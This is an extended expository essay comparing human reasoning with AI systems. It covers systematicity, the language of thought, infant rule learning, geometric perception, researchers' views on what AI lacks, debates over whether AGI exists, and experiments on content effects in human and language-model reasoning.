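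Experiments can test how systematically people think. Phillips and Halford cite psychological data in which people generalized purely by structure, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would expect. In Phillips and Halford's simulations, two widely used kinds of network generalized less than people did, but tensor networks overcame this limitation, so the result depended on the kind of network.

The philosophers did not settle the dispute. Fodor still rejected Smolensky's solution in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997). In *Systematicity redux* (2009), McLaughlin restated the challenge as a dilemma: a network theory is inadequate if it cannot explain systematicity, and it is no alternative to symbols if it explains systematicity by implementing a symbol system.

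The dilemma is more of a problem for someone who wants a new theory of the mind than for an engineer, who would be happy with a network that implemented a symbol system, particularly if training alone could produce it. In 1990 Smolensky doubted that training could do this. He thought the learning procedures of the time were too weak for a network to discover how to represent sentences, so he worked out the representation himself. He also didn't want the network merely to imitate a symbolic program, because he expected the result to be as brittle as the original.

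### The language of thought today

Fodor called his positive theory the language of thought: the idea that people think in an inner system of symbols that combine as words do, whatever language they speak. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The best game in town* (2022), defend an updated version. They list six properties that such a system has:

- Its thoughts have discrete constituents, as a sentence has separate words.
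- Roles and fillers are independent, so the concept of Ann is the same whether she loves or is loved.
- Thoughts have predicate–argument structure, which means that they apply a property or relation to things, as "loves" applies to Ann and Bob.
- It has logical operators, such as "not", "or" and "if".
- Its thoughts are inferentially promiscuous: they can take part in reasoning about any subject, wherever they came from.
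- Its content is abstract, so it can represent a dog without representing how any particular dog looks or sounds.

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argue that these properties turn up together in many parts of psychology, including how adults perceive objects and how infants and animals reason. For example, in an experiment by Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018), infants of 12 and 19 months watched two objects with identical tops go behind a screen. A cup then scooped up one of them, with only the top showing, and the other object came into view. The infants looked longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong object, as they would if they had reasoned "it is A or B, and it is not A, so it is B". But they could perhaps have formed the same expectation by tracking which object was where, without anything like the words "or" and "not".

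This version of the theory is more modest than Fodor and Pylyshyn's because it allows that the mind may also contain associative structures and something like deep neural networks. Lupyan, whose work on pattern matching came up earlier, still thinks it goes too far. In *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023), he argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators all predict human thinking poorly, and that the theory describes how people ought to think. The psychologist Joshua Hartshorne accepts that people have language-like representations but says that no one can understand them apart from the rest of the mind. If he is right, researchers should ask which tasks depend on symbols and which on association, rather than whether thinking is one or the other.

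A mind could have all six properties and still not know that a tower of blocks is about to fall. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2017) lists ingredients that include knowledge of the world as well as a way to combine ideas. One is intuitive physics. Infants as young as two months expect objects to go on existing and not to pass through each other, according to a summary of the work by the NYU Center for Data Science. A learner with this knowledge can imagine taking a block from a tower and predict whether the rest will fall. Another ingredient is intuitive psychology, the expectation that others have goals and pursue them efficiently. Someone watching an expert play a video game can use it to work out what the expert is trying to do, and so learn much faster.

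The remaining ingredients concern how people build new models. A causal model represents how something came about, and composition builds such a model from reusable parts. Handwriting illustrates both. A person who sees one example of an unfamiliar letter can recognize it in someone else's writing, draw it, break it into strokes and invent other letters in the same style. In 2015 Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum built a program that represents a letter as a sequence of pen strokes. Given one example of a new letter, it had to pick out the same letter from 20 in the same alphabet. It was wrong 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for people and 8 percent for the best neural network they tested. But the researchers had built in the idea that letters consist of strokes, and the program had no knowledge beyond letters.

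Lake's other example was the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's game-playing network trained on about 924 hours of play, while the professional player it was compared with had practised for two hours. Early versions of the network scored below 10 percent of the human level, and improved ones reached 96 percent. Lake thought flexibility mattered too. A person who has learned the game can switch to catching as many fish as possible or to teaching a friend, while the network would have needed extensive retraining. A language model today can at least take a new goal from a written instruction, so not all neural networks have this weakness.

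### Seven-month-olds and made-up sentences

If people use rules that work for any content, they might show it before they have had much chance to learn. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who later became a leading critic of deep learning, tested this with colleagues in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants* (1999). They played 16 infants two minutes of three-syllable "sentences". Some infants heard an ABA pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and the others heard an ABB pattern, such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and measured how long each infant looked at a flashing light during each sentence.

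On average, the infants looked for 9.0 seconds when the pattern was unfamiliar and 6.3 seconds when it was familiar. Fifteen of the 16 showed this difference. In a second experiment, the researchers chose the syllables more carefully so that the infants could not succeed by learning a sequence of sound features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants. A third experiment compared AAB with ABB. Both patterns contain a doubled syllable, so the infants could not tell them apart just by noticing the doubling.

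Marcus argued that the infants had learned a rule with variables, such as "the third item is the same as the first", and that a common kind of neural network could not have learned it. In a network with a separate input unit for each syllable, backpropagation changes the weights from each unit in proportion to that unit's activation. Because "wo" never occurs in training, its unit's activation is always zero and its weights never change. What the network learns about "ga" therefore doesn't carry over to "wo".

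Network modellers replied that infants hear similarities between syllables. "Wo" shares sound features with syllables they have already heard, and a network that represents those features can apply some of what it learned about those syllables to "wo". The modellers added that a seven-month-old has already heard months of speech. Jeff Elman first trained a network to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before it. The network could then learn to distinguish the two patterns, even in new syllables. Marcus objected that the training signal had supplied the crucial information, which syllables were the same, and that nobody gives infants this information.

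That is a fair objection to Elman's simulation, but the infants may have shown something narrower than a general ability to learn rules. In 2007 Ansgar Endress, Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and Jacques Mehler tested adults with musical tones. The adults easily learned patterns based on repetition, but had great trouble with equally simple patterns such as low, high, middle. This suggests that people are especially sensitive to repetition, which would also explain what the infants did. Hugh Rabagliati, Brock Ferguson and Casey Lew-Williams (2019) pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found that infants were most likely to learn such patterns from meaningful material, such as speech. If infants were learning rules that apply to anything, the material should not matter, although they may just pay more attention to things that mean something to them.

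### People, baboons and the odd quadrilateral

Geometry provides a more direct comparison, because people, animals and networks can all do the same task. *Sensitivity to Geometric Shape Regularity in Humans and Baboons* (2021), by Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues, compares all three. Each display had six four-sided figures. Five were the same shape in different sizes and orientations, and the sixth was that shape with one corner moved. The task was to find the sixth, and a random guess would be right one time in six. The researchers used 11 shapes, from a square to a figure with no right angles, parallel sides or equal sides, and always moved the corner by the same amount.

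About 600 French adults took part online, and they found the odd figure much more easily when the other five were regular. A displaced corner was obvious in a square but easy to miss in an irregular figure. French kindergartners showed the same effect, and so did Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling. Baboons that had learned to pick the odd picture out of six did better than chance with the quadrilaterals, but regular shapes gave them no particular advantage even after long training.

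The researchers then compared two kinds of model. A neural network trained to recognize objects in photographs predicted which shapes were hard for baboons, but not which were hard for people. A symbolic model predicted the human results well. It described each figure by a list of exact properties, such as whether two sides are parallel or two angles equal, and predicted that the odd figure would be easy to find when its list differed greatly from the others' lists. The researchers proposed that people see even simple shapes partly symbolically, and that this may set humans apart from other primates.

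Not all networks fail this way. *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks* (2024), by Declan Campbell and colleagues, reports that larger networks trained on far more images showed the human advantage for regular shapes on similar tests, though no one had given them a list of geometric properties. The 2021 result is still good evidence of a difference between people and baboons, but it no longer supports the claim that a network needs built-in symbols to behave as people do.

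It is less clear whether the large networks do it the way people do. They were trained on images of huge numbers of buildings, screens and diagrams, which are full of right angles, whereas the Himba adults had seen far fewer such objects. In a 2025 study, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues recorded brain activity while people looked at shapes. The older kind of network could account for the early visual response but not for later activity in parietal and frontal areas. Exact geometric properties could account for the later activity, as could newer vision networks based on the transformer. The two explanations may be compatible, if training on enough images leads a network to represent something close to those properties.

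### What the critics think AI still lacks

Marcus thinks AI needs to combine networks that learn from examples with programs that manipulate symbols, an approach often called neurosymbolic AI. In a June 2025 essay on his Substack, he argued that language models fail because they don't build and update explicit models of the world. A chess program stores the position of every piece and updates it after each move. A language model can state the rules of chess correctly and still make an illegal move, which Marcus took as a sign that it has no reliable record of the board.

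The following month, he argued that the industry had started to adopt his approach without admitting it. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did better when they could write computer code and run it, and code is a symbolic system. This is a reasonable point, but it makes his view less of an obstacle to present methods. If a language model with access to a programming language counts as a hybrid, then engineers already have the basic idea and may only need to refine it. That same month, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without software for formal proof. So a separate symbolic component was not necessary even for a task that seems made for one. (Marcus could reply that the networks had learned to manipulate symbols internally, but then training would have produced what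 he thought engineers had to add.)

Melanie Mitchell thinks AI lacks robust concepts, which she defines as mental models of categories, situations and events that let people infer causes and predict the results of actions, even in unfamiliar circumstances. Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, from early 2024, describes a test that she and Martha Lewis used. If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? People and language models both answer ijkm. The researchers then reordered the alphabet, for example by swapping b and u. Now aucd changes to auce, and qrst should change to qrsb, because b comes after t. People still did well, while the GPT models they tested did much worse. Mitchell did not rule out that machines could come to understand the world as well as people do. The Science News writer added that if machine understanding ever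 resembled the human kind, it would probably not be based on language models, because they start with language and would have to get concepts from it, while babies learn concepts before language.

*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, a 2025 paper from Mitchell's group, tested models on coloured-grid puzzles, each built around a simple concept such as "inside" or "above". François Chollet devised the puzzle format to measure how well a system handles new problems. The researchers asked for both the answer and the rule behind it. When the grids were given as text, some models matched people's accuracy. But even the best models stated the intended concept much less often than people did, and more often relied on a superficial feature that happened to work. When the grids were given as images, accuracy fell sharply, though the models often stated the right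 rule and failed to apply it. Accuracy scores can therefore overstate or understate a model's grasp of concepts. The stated rules are also imperfect evidence, because a model's explanation of an answer may be invented afterwards, as people's often are.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks, disagrees with Marcus about symbols. He thinks networks can reason with lists of numbers, but that they need to learn a world model by observation and use it to plan. In 2025, he said repeatedly that making language models larger would not produce human-level AI. That November, he announced he was leaving Meta to start a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. Its stated goal was to build systems that understand the physical world, have lasting memory, reason, and plan complex sequences of actions.

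LeCun thinks it is a mistake to train a network to predict every detail of what it will see. In a video of a street, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, but it may be possible to predict where the cars will go. His design, called a joint embedding predictive architecture, first turns the scene into a list of numbers, s, and learns to predict only the list for what comes next. This lets training drop details that are impossible to predict. To plan, the system turns a picture of the goal into another list, g, and looks for the actions a₁, a₂, … that make this distance as small as possible:

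‖P(s, a₁, a₂, …) − g‖

Here P is the list the system predicts it would have after those actions. The robot carries out the first action, looks again and makes a new plan.

Meta tested the design in June 2025 with a system called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of video, and then from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, which taught it what the arm's movements do. It could then control arms in laboratories that it had no recordings from, and it picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65 to 80 percent of attempts. The experiment shows that a network can learn a world model largely from watching and use it to act. But these tasks took seconds, and people gave the system pictures of the intermediate steps as well as the goal, so the experiment offers little evidence about the long plans that LeCun says language models cannot make.

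## Views that separate how people think from what AI needs

Hinton thinks people reason mostly by analogy, yet he expects AI to need more breakthroughs. Someone else could disagree with him on both points, believing that the mind is a complicated collection of rules and models but that engineers will match its results without copying any of it. Each of the four possible combinations of views on these two questions has well-known researchers who hold it.

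Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from trial, error and reward), and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes both believe human thinking depends on a simple principle that present AI lacks. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, has come close to their view. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, disagree about whether scaling will be enough. In the table, "simple" means that human thinking comes mainly from one general process or way of learning.

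| | Major new ideas needed | Scaling and refinement enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking is simple** | Sutton: language models don't learn from experience as animals do. Byrnes: nobody has found the brain's learning algorithm. Sutskever: people have a better way of learning. | Agüera y Arcas: brains and language models both work by prediction, and AI is already general. |
| **Thinking is not simple** | Marcus: AI needs explicit symbols. Hassabis: AI lacks several abilities, and probably one or two ideas. | Amodei: people start with more built in, and training at scale makes up for it. |

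Amodei's and Hassabis's places in the table are approximate. Amodei is in the bottom row only because he thinks evolution built a lot into the brain, and his argument doesn't depend on whether thinking is simple. Hassabis is close to the line between the columns because he accepts that scaling alone might work.

### A simple principle that AI still lacks

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He called language a small veneer on top. A squirrel learns by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting, without being shown examples of correct behaviour. Sutton thinks people learn in basically the same way.

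A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, which Sutton distinguishes from learning what will happen. He also thinks the model has no real goal. A chess player who makes a bad move eventually finds out by losing, but nothing in an ordinary conversation defines the right reply, so the model has no way to keep learning from its mistakes.

Even a learner with a goal has to work out which of its actions helped, perhaps long before the final result. Sutton's solution, temporal difference learning, uses a value function V, which estimates how well things will turn out from a given state. After each step, the learner moves its old estimate towards the new one:

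V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the state before the step, s′ the state after it, r any reward received during the step, and α a small step size. A γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50 percent, captures a piece, and then estimates it at 70 percent. With no reward yet and γ = 1, the part in brackets is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. If α is 0.1, the estimate for the earlier position rises to 0.52. The same 0.2 can serve as an immediate reward for the capture, before the game is over.

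Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power keep beating methods that rely on human knowledge. Many people cite it as a reason to scale language models. Sutton agrees that these models use huge amounts of computing power, but points out that they also depend on huge amounts of human knowledge in the form of text. He expects systems that get their data from experience to overtake them.

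Reinforcement learning is decades old, but Sutton thinks AI still needs a new method to make learning carry over well from one situation to another. Standard training finds weights that solve the problems in the training data, but in his view nothing in it favours solutions that generalize well. When a network does generalize well, he says, it is because researchers kept trying designs until one worked.

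Patel suggested that imitation could give a model a good starting point for learning by trial and error. Models that had reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad seemed to him to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a machine can compute the consequences of its assumptions but has to learn the consequences of acting in the world. Patel has the stronger argument about goals, since a model that earns a reward for each correct proof has a goal in Sutton's own sense. But that doesn't answer the point about learning after training ends. A reader of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary on the interview, suggested that the whole system could learn continually, for example by keeping notes, even if the language model inside it did not.

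Sutton's squirrel comparison also leaves out how much people learn from each other. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so each generation has to copy the last. Sutton accepted this but called copying a small addition to trial and error. Copying may be a small addition as a mechanism, but people would not have built semiconductors without it, and human-level AI has to be able to do that kind of work.

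Byrnes (2025) looks for the missing principle in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm from a random start. Byrnes thinks this algorithm accounts for most of human intelligence, and that it must be fairly compact because the instructions for building a brain fit in the genome. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to the brain's design, though none of these had any obvious connection to life on the African savannah. A person can also learn to control an unfamiliar robot within hours, with no research project to prepare them. Byrnes expects a future AI to learn this way, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train it.

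The genome's small size doesn't show that the brain's learning procedure is simple, or that it differs much from the ones engineers already use. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each. That is too little to hold everything an adult knows, so people must learn most of it. But it is enough to hold a complicated learning procedure, and the program that trains a transformer is far shorter. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, who had worked on models of deeper brain structures, thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does: build a giant predictive model of the world. If so, human-level AI might be a language model with some additions.

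Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* observed that much of what goes into a modern language model also has a simple core, which would fit in a 30-page guide but still took many years of research to develop. So even if Byrnes is right about the brain, its algorithm could take a long time to find. Byrnes also believes that language models will never reach human level, but he says he won't argue for that in the essay. The essay makes a better case that a more efficient way of learning exists than that AI needs it.

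### The same results by other means

Amodei has held since 2017 that clever techniques matter much less than computing power, plenty of good and varied data, long training, and an objective that keeps producing improvement as training grows. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he gave about a 90 percent chance of having what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years.

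Amodei accepted that language models don't learn as people do. A baby's brain already has much of its structure from evolution, while a network starts with random weights. He therefore compared training to something between evolution and the learning a person does in one lifetime, which would explain why a model needs so much more text than a child hears. He also thought that learning on the job might not need a breakthrough, because broad training already covers a lot and a model can read a lot about a particular job before starting it. Amodei sells these models, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but people without that interest also separate intelligence from the way brains produce it.

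The neuroscientist Dean Buonomano, whose laboratory trains slices of brain tissue to predict pulses of light, argues in an essay described by The Transmitter (2025) that AI will probably keep succeeding even as it moves away from neuroscience. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, the philosopher Michael Pelczar argues that an intelligent mind, even a conscious one, need not work like a brain on the inside. He thinks it is enough for its inputs and outputs to be organized in a comparable way.

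Separating how people think from what AI needs is a good reply to anyone who says that AI must fail because it doesn't think as people do. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without playing as people do. But a different method is only useful if someone can build a system that uses it. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin describes an old thought experiment about a look-up table containing a suitable reply to every possible typed input. Such a table could pass any written test, but it might have to be larger than the visible universe.

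Chess had a practical alternative to copying human thought because its rules define winning exactly, so engineers could tell whether their search was working without knowing how a master chooses a move. Many jobs, such as running a restaurant, are less well defined. Byrnes uses this example in a reply to a reader of *Foom & Doom 1* who saw no important difference between an AI that simply learns a skill and one that gets it from training that other AIs prepare. Byrnes expects developers of language models to collect emails and files from many successful restaurant owners, or to build a simulated restaurant for practice. Human owners need neither, because they can open a restaurant and learn. Nobody knows how they do this, so nobody knows which data or simulation would be a good enough substitute. The data may also be expensive or may not exist.

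This objection is much stronger for work that leaves few records and takes years to show whether it succeeded than it is for programming. Programming leaves an enormous written record, and a computer can check whether code passes its tests.

### One or two ideas short

Hassabis wants to push scaling as far as it will go. In December 2025 he said that scaled-up versions of present systems would at least be a key part of human-level AI and might be all of it, but he guessed that it would take one or two more breakthroughs. The following month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade. He has said that today's systems lack, among other things, continual learning, long-term memory, better planning over long periods, and consistency, since a system can solve olympiad problems and still make elementary mistakes. His list suggests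 that he sees intelligence as having several parts, and in a 2017 review he and three colleagues described the brain as modular, with separate but interacting systems for functions such as memory and language.

Sutskever's position is more surprising, because he did as much as anyone to make scaling the standard approach. In another interview with Patel, in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said another age of research was beginning. He thought a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but not transform what AI can do.

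Sutskever thinks AI mainly lacks the ability to generalize. He compared a language model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. He expects a student who does well after only 100 hours to have a better career. Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, he said, but it can't have prepared them specifically for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. He took people's ability to learn these subjects as a sign that they just have a better way of learning.

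Sutskever also suggested that emotions work like a value function in reinforcement learning, letting people judge how well they are doing before they know the outcome. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still solve small puzzles but took hours to choose his socks. Sutskever expected it to take five to twenty years to build a system that learns as well as a person. He said he had ideas for improving generalization but would not discuss them in public.

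"Continual learning" and "better generalization" are abilities, though, and the lack of an ability doesn't show that AI needs a breakthrough to gain it. In early 2021, James McClelland also listed missing abilities in *Could the AI of our dreams ever become reality?* McClelland, who helped train the past-tense network, accepts half of each main view. He thinks people naturally think by fitting many constraints together, but that science also depends on invented tools such as logic, which people have to learn. He thought AI mostly lacked the ability to explain its own choices and to start an unfamiliar puzzle from written instructions, among other abilities, though he noted that GPT-3 might have the beginnings of the first. Within a few years, language models were doing both, at least in simple cases, after more scaling and extra training on instructions.

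Another item on his list is harder to test for. In a story McClelland believes he heard from Fodor, a bridge player is about to play an easy hand when he notices that someone who has seen everyone's cards is still watching. He concludes that the hand must contain a trap, finds the only possible one, and wins by planning for it. McClelland's point was that anything can turn out to be relevant when people think. No test can cover everything that might be relevant, so it is difficult to say when an AI system can think this way or what it would take to make it do so.

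### Whether human-level AI already exists

Some people think human-level AI already exists, though they usually call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which often means roughly the same thing. In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig compared the language models of the time to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but unlike its predecessors, it could be programmed for many kinds of task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought language models had achieved generality in the same way, and that later systems would improve on them as later computers improved on ENIAC. Agüera y Arcas also thinks the underlying process is simple. In his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, he argues that brains, like language models,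 are fundamentally predictors.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. They started from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argued that it doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either, or a humanlike way of thinking, since the human brain is only one kind of intelligent system. As Erika Johnson reported for the University of California, they described three levels of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance such as an olympiad gold medal, and revolutionary discovery. In one test of conversation, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73 percent of the time. The researchers said that leading models had reached the first two levels, and that few people reach the third.

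They also answered the objection that language models need far more examples than children do. They said a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took one year. That is true of chess, where the master has already learned the skill and the game stays the same. It is less convincing for a job that keeps changing, where learning quickly is part of doing the job well.

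In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accused them of weakening the definition. A widely cited 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which takes more than doing well on tests. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors also argued that very different processes can produce the same answers. For example, when people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts using different criteria. People withheld judgment when the evidence was thin, while the models tended to stay confident.

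If human-level AI is about results, a difference in criteria matters only when it leads to bad ones. Misplaced confidence is a bad result, since it would harm anyone who relied on the ratings. The news example is therefore a better argument than the general point about processes, at least while models keep making that mistake.

In another published reply, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objected to comparing people and language models by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. Engineers know that a language model works by statistically predicting tokens, and he thinks this explains its behaviour without supposing that it is intelligent. But the same reasoning would wrongly imply that people aren't intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of cells and signals. Vannacci could reply that people are intelligent by definition, since the concept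 of intelligence comes from them, but then his argument would have no bearing on what machines can do.

Much of this dispute is about definitions. A system might give expert answers in every field but act only when someone sets it a task, and learn nothing lasting from the work. Chen and his co-authors would count it as generally intelligent, because they think an oracle that only answers questions can be intelligent. Byrnes would not, because his standard is an AI that could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. The system also falls short of human-level AI as defined at the outset, because it can't get better at a job.

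Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that AI progress follows a single scale, approaching human level and then passing it. They expect AI to keep combining superhuman abilities with subhuman ones, which would make any single threshold partly arbitrary. Companies may still have to agree on one. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which Microsoft keeps the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI says it has reached AGI. An independent panel of experts would then have to decide whether OpenAI was right.

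## Whether people's everyday reasoning is pattern matching

Psychologists have mostly tested ordinary adults to find out whether a problem's content changes how well people reason, beginning with a puzzle from the 1960s. Unlike infants and baboons, these adults can explain their answers, and they haven't trained for years on one subject as chess masters have.

### Four cards and a beer

In 1966 Peter Wason devised a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To find out whether the rule is true, someone must turn over E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. Most people choose E and 4, or E alone, although nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule. When Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird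 pooled four experiments in 1970, only 5 of 128 people had chosen just E and 7.

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a drinking-age version of the card task. The students imagined they were police officers enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Each of the four cards stood for a person, and they showed "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16". Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, while none solved a version with letters and numbers. A person who applied the same logical rule regardless of content should have found the two versions about equally easy.

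The students may have been remembering cases of under-age drinking, and Griggs and Cox had some evidence for this. British people had earlier done very well with a rule about which envelopes needed a more expensive stamp, which resembled a real British postal rule, but it didn't help the Florida students, who had never lived under one. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak showed in 1985 that memory of particular cases is not the whole explanation. They used a rule with no concrete content: to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P. About 61 percent of people solved this version, compared with 19 percent for the version with letters and numbers. Nobody has memories of action A, so these people seem to have recognized the general pattern of a permission. This is abstract pattern matching, though someone who believes that thinking uses symbolic rules could equally call it a rule that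 people apply only to permissions.

Another objection, from Fodor, is that the two versions are different problems. The police officer takes the drinking rule for granted and looks for people who break it, while the person with the letters and numbers has to find out whether the rule is true. The correct cards correspond, but people may do better with the drinking rule because they understand the task better. This makes the card task weaker evidence that content changes how people reason.

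### When belief competes with logic

Syllogisms avoid this problem because an experimenter can swap two terms without changing anything else. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) used arguments like this one: no cigarettes are cheap, and some addictive things are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. This is valid, because the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" keeps the argument valid but changes its conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive", which few people believe.

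The researchers also used invalid arguments. In one, the premises are that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion is that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The premises could be true and the conclusion false if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. But the conclusion is true in the real world, so a person may accept the argument without checking it.

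In most conditions the students read the premises inside a short passage like a news article. The researchers told them to assume everything in it was true and asked whether the conclusion had to follow. The table gives the percentage who accepted each kind of argument in the three experiments.

| Argument | First (24 students) | Second (64 students) | Third (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
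| Valid, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

Belief and logic both had large effects on students' answers. In the third experiment, the instructions stressed twice that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically, yet two thirds still accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. But students also accepted unbelievable conclusions far more often when the argument was valid, which they could not have done just by comparing each conclusion with what they already believed.

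The students also explained their answers aloud. Among those who gave explanations in the second experiment, 24 of the 29 who accepted the valid but unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with only one of the 19 who rejected it. Some students may have invented their explanations afterwards, a possibility that Evans and colleagues considered. The difference was much weaker in the third experiment, where students thought aloud as they worked.

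Each student in the third experiment judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and a student's answer to one barely predicted their answer to the other. Evans and colleagues concluded that logic and belief compete within each person, rather than that some people are logical and others follow their beliefs. If so, a theory of thinking has to explain both why people are sensitive to an argument's form and why they are bad at ignoring its content.

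### Soup on the table

People rarely have to judge syllogisms in daily life, so Studdiford and Lupyan tested reasoning about everyday causes and effects. They wrote 433 problems and gave them to 46 language models and 142 people. Each person answered 55. In one problem, soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Does the soup get warmer or colder? People read the scenario, pressed a key to see the two options, and chose the more likely one. Other problems gave the outcome and asked for the cause.

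People were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the soup was on the stove, 85 percent knew that it would get warmer. When it was on the table, only 31 percent said it would get colder. Yet when the problem stated that the soup got colder and asked where it had been, 95 percent correctly chose the table over the stove. Someone who used the same mental model of soup and stoves each time should have been about as good at predicting the temperature change from the location as at inferring the location from the temperature change.

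The researchers then changed only the food or drink. When it was coffee, 79 percent correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1 percent did when it was stew.

Some of these mistakes may be reasonable interpretations. People seldom turn on a stove for no reason, so a reader may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. The answer "warmer" might therefore come from a good understanding of how people cook. The assumption is less natural for coffee, which people don't usually heat in a pan. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their problems are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked for the more likely option.

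Mistakes on the compass problems, like the one about Chicago and the painting, are harder to excuse. When Milwaukee was east of Ali and he turned around, only 33 percent of people said it was still east of him. They did about as badly with a painting (31 percent). Across all the compass problems, people were right 64 percent of the time about distant places and 58 percent of the time about nearby objects. This difference fits the idea that people think of a map when asked about a city and of a room when asked about a painting.

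If that explanation is right, people should do worse with distant places when the problems use "in front of" and "behind", which suit a room better than a map. They did better with distant places on these problems too, by 75 percent to 67, although the paper's discussion reports the opposite. The compass problems therefore show clearly that people make errors a simple rule would prevent, but they are weaker evidence about why people make them.

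The errors were more than carelessness. The researchers tested a second group (the paper gives its size as both 70 and 49) and later repeated problems that people had got wrong. Getting a problem wrong the first time multiplied the odds of getting it wrong again by about 3.8, and people wrote justifications for their mistakes. Still, someone who answers dozens of problems online may put little thought into any of them, and could make the same hasty assumption twice.

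The kinds of problem that were hard for people were also hard for language models. The closest match was Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small model from Google. Its confidence in the right answer had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across the 22 combinations of topic and question type. The correlation was only 0.40 when problems differed only in a word that should not matter, such as "coffee" or "stew". Neither the frequency of short word sequences nor the predictions of GPT-2, a much older language model, explained the similarity between models and people.

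### Switching off parts of a model

People and models can make the same mistakes for different reasons. To find out what caused the models' mistakes, Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads, the many attention operations that run in parallel in each layer of a transformer. They looked for heads that responded to the relation in a problem, such as "north of", and heads that responded to the things it relates, such as a painting.

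For each problem they wrote three versions that changed the relation and therefore the answer, and three that changed only irrelevant content. They then ran the original problem, but replaced one head's output with the output it had produced for one of the other versions. They measured the effect like this:

Δ = D − D′

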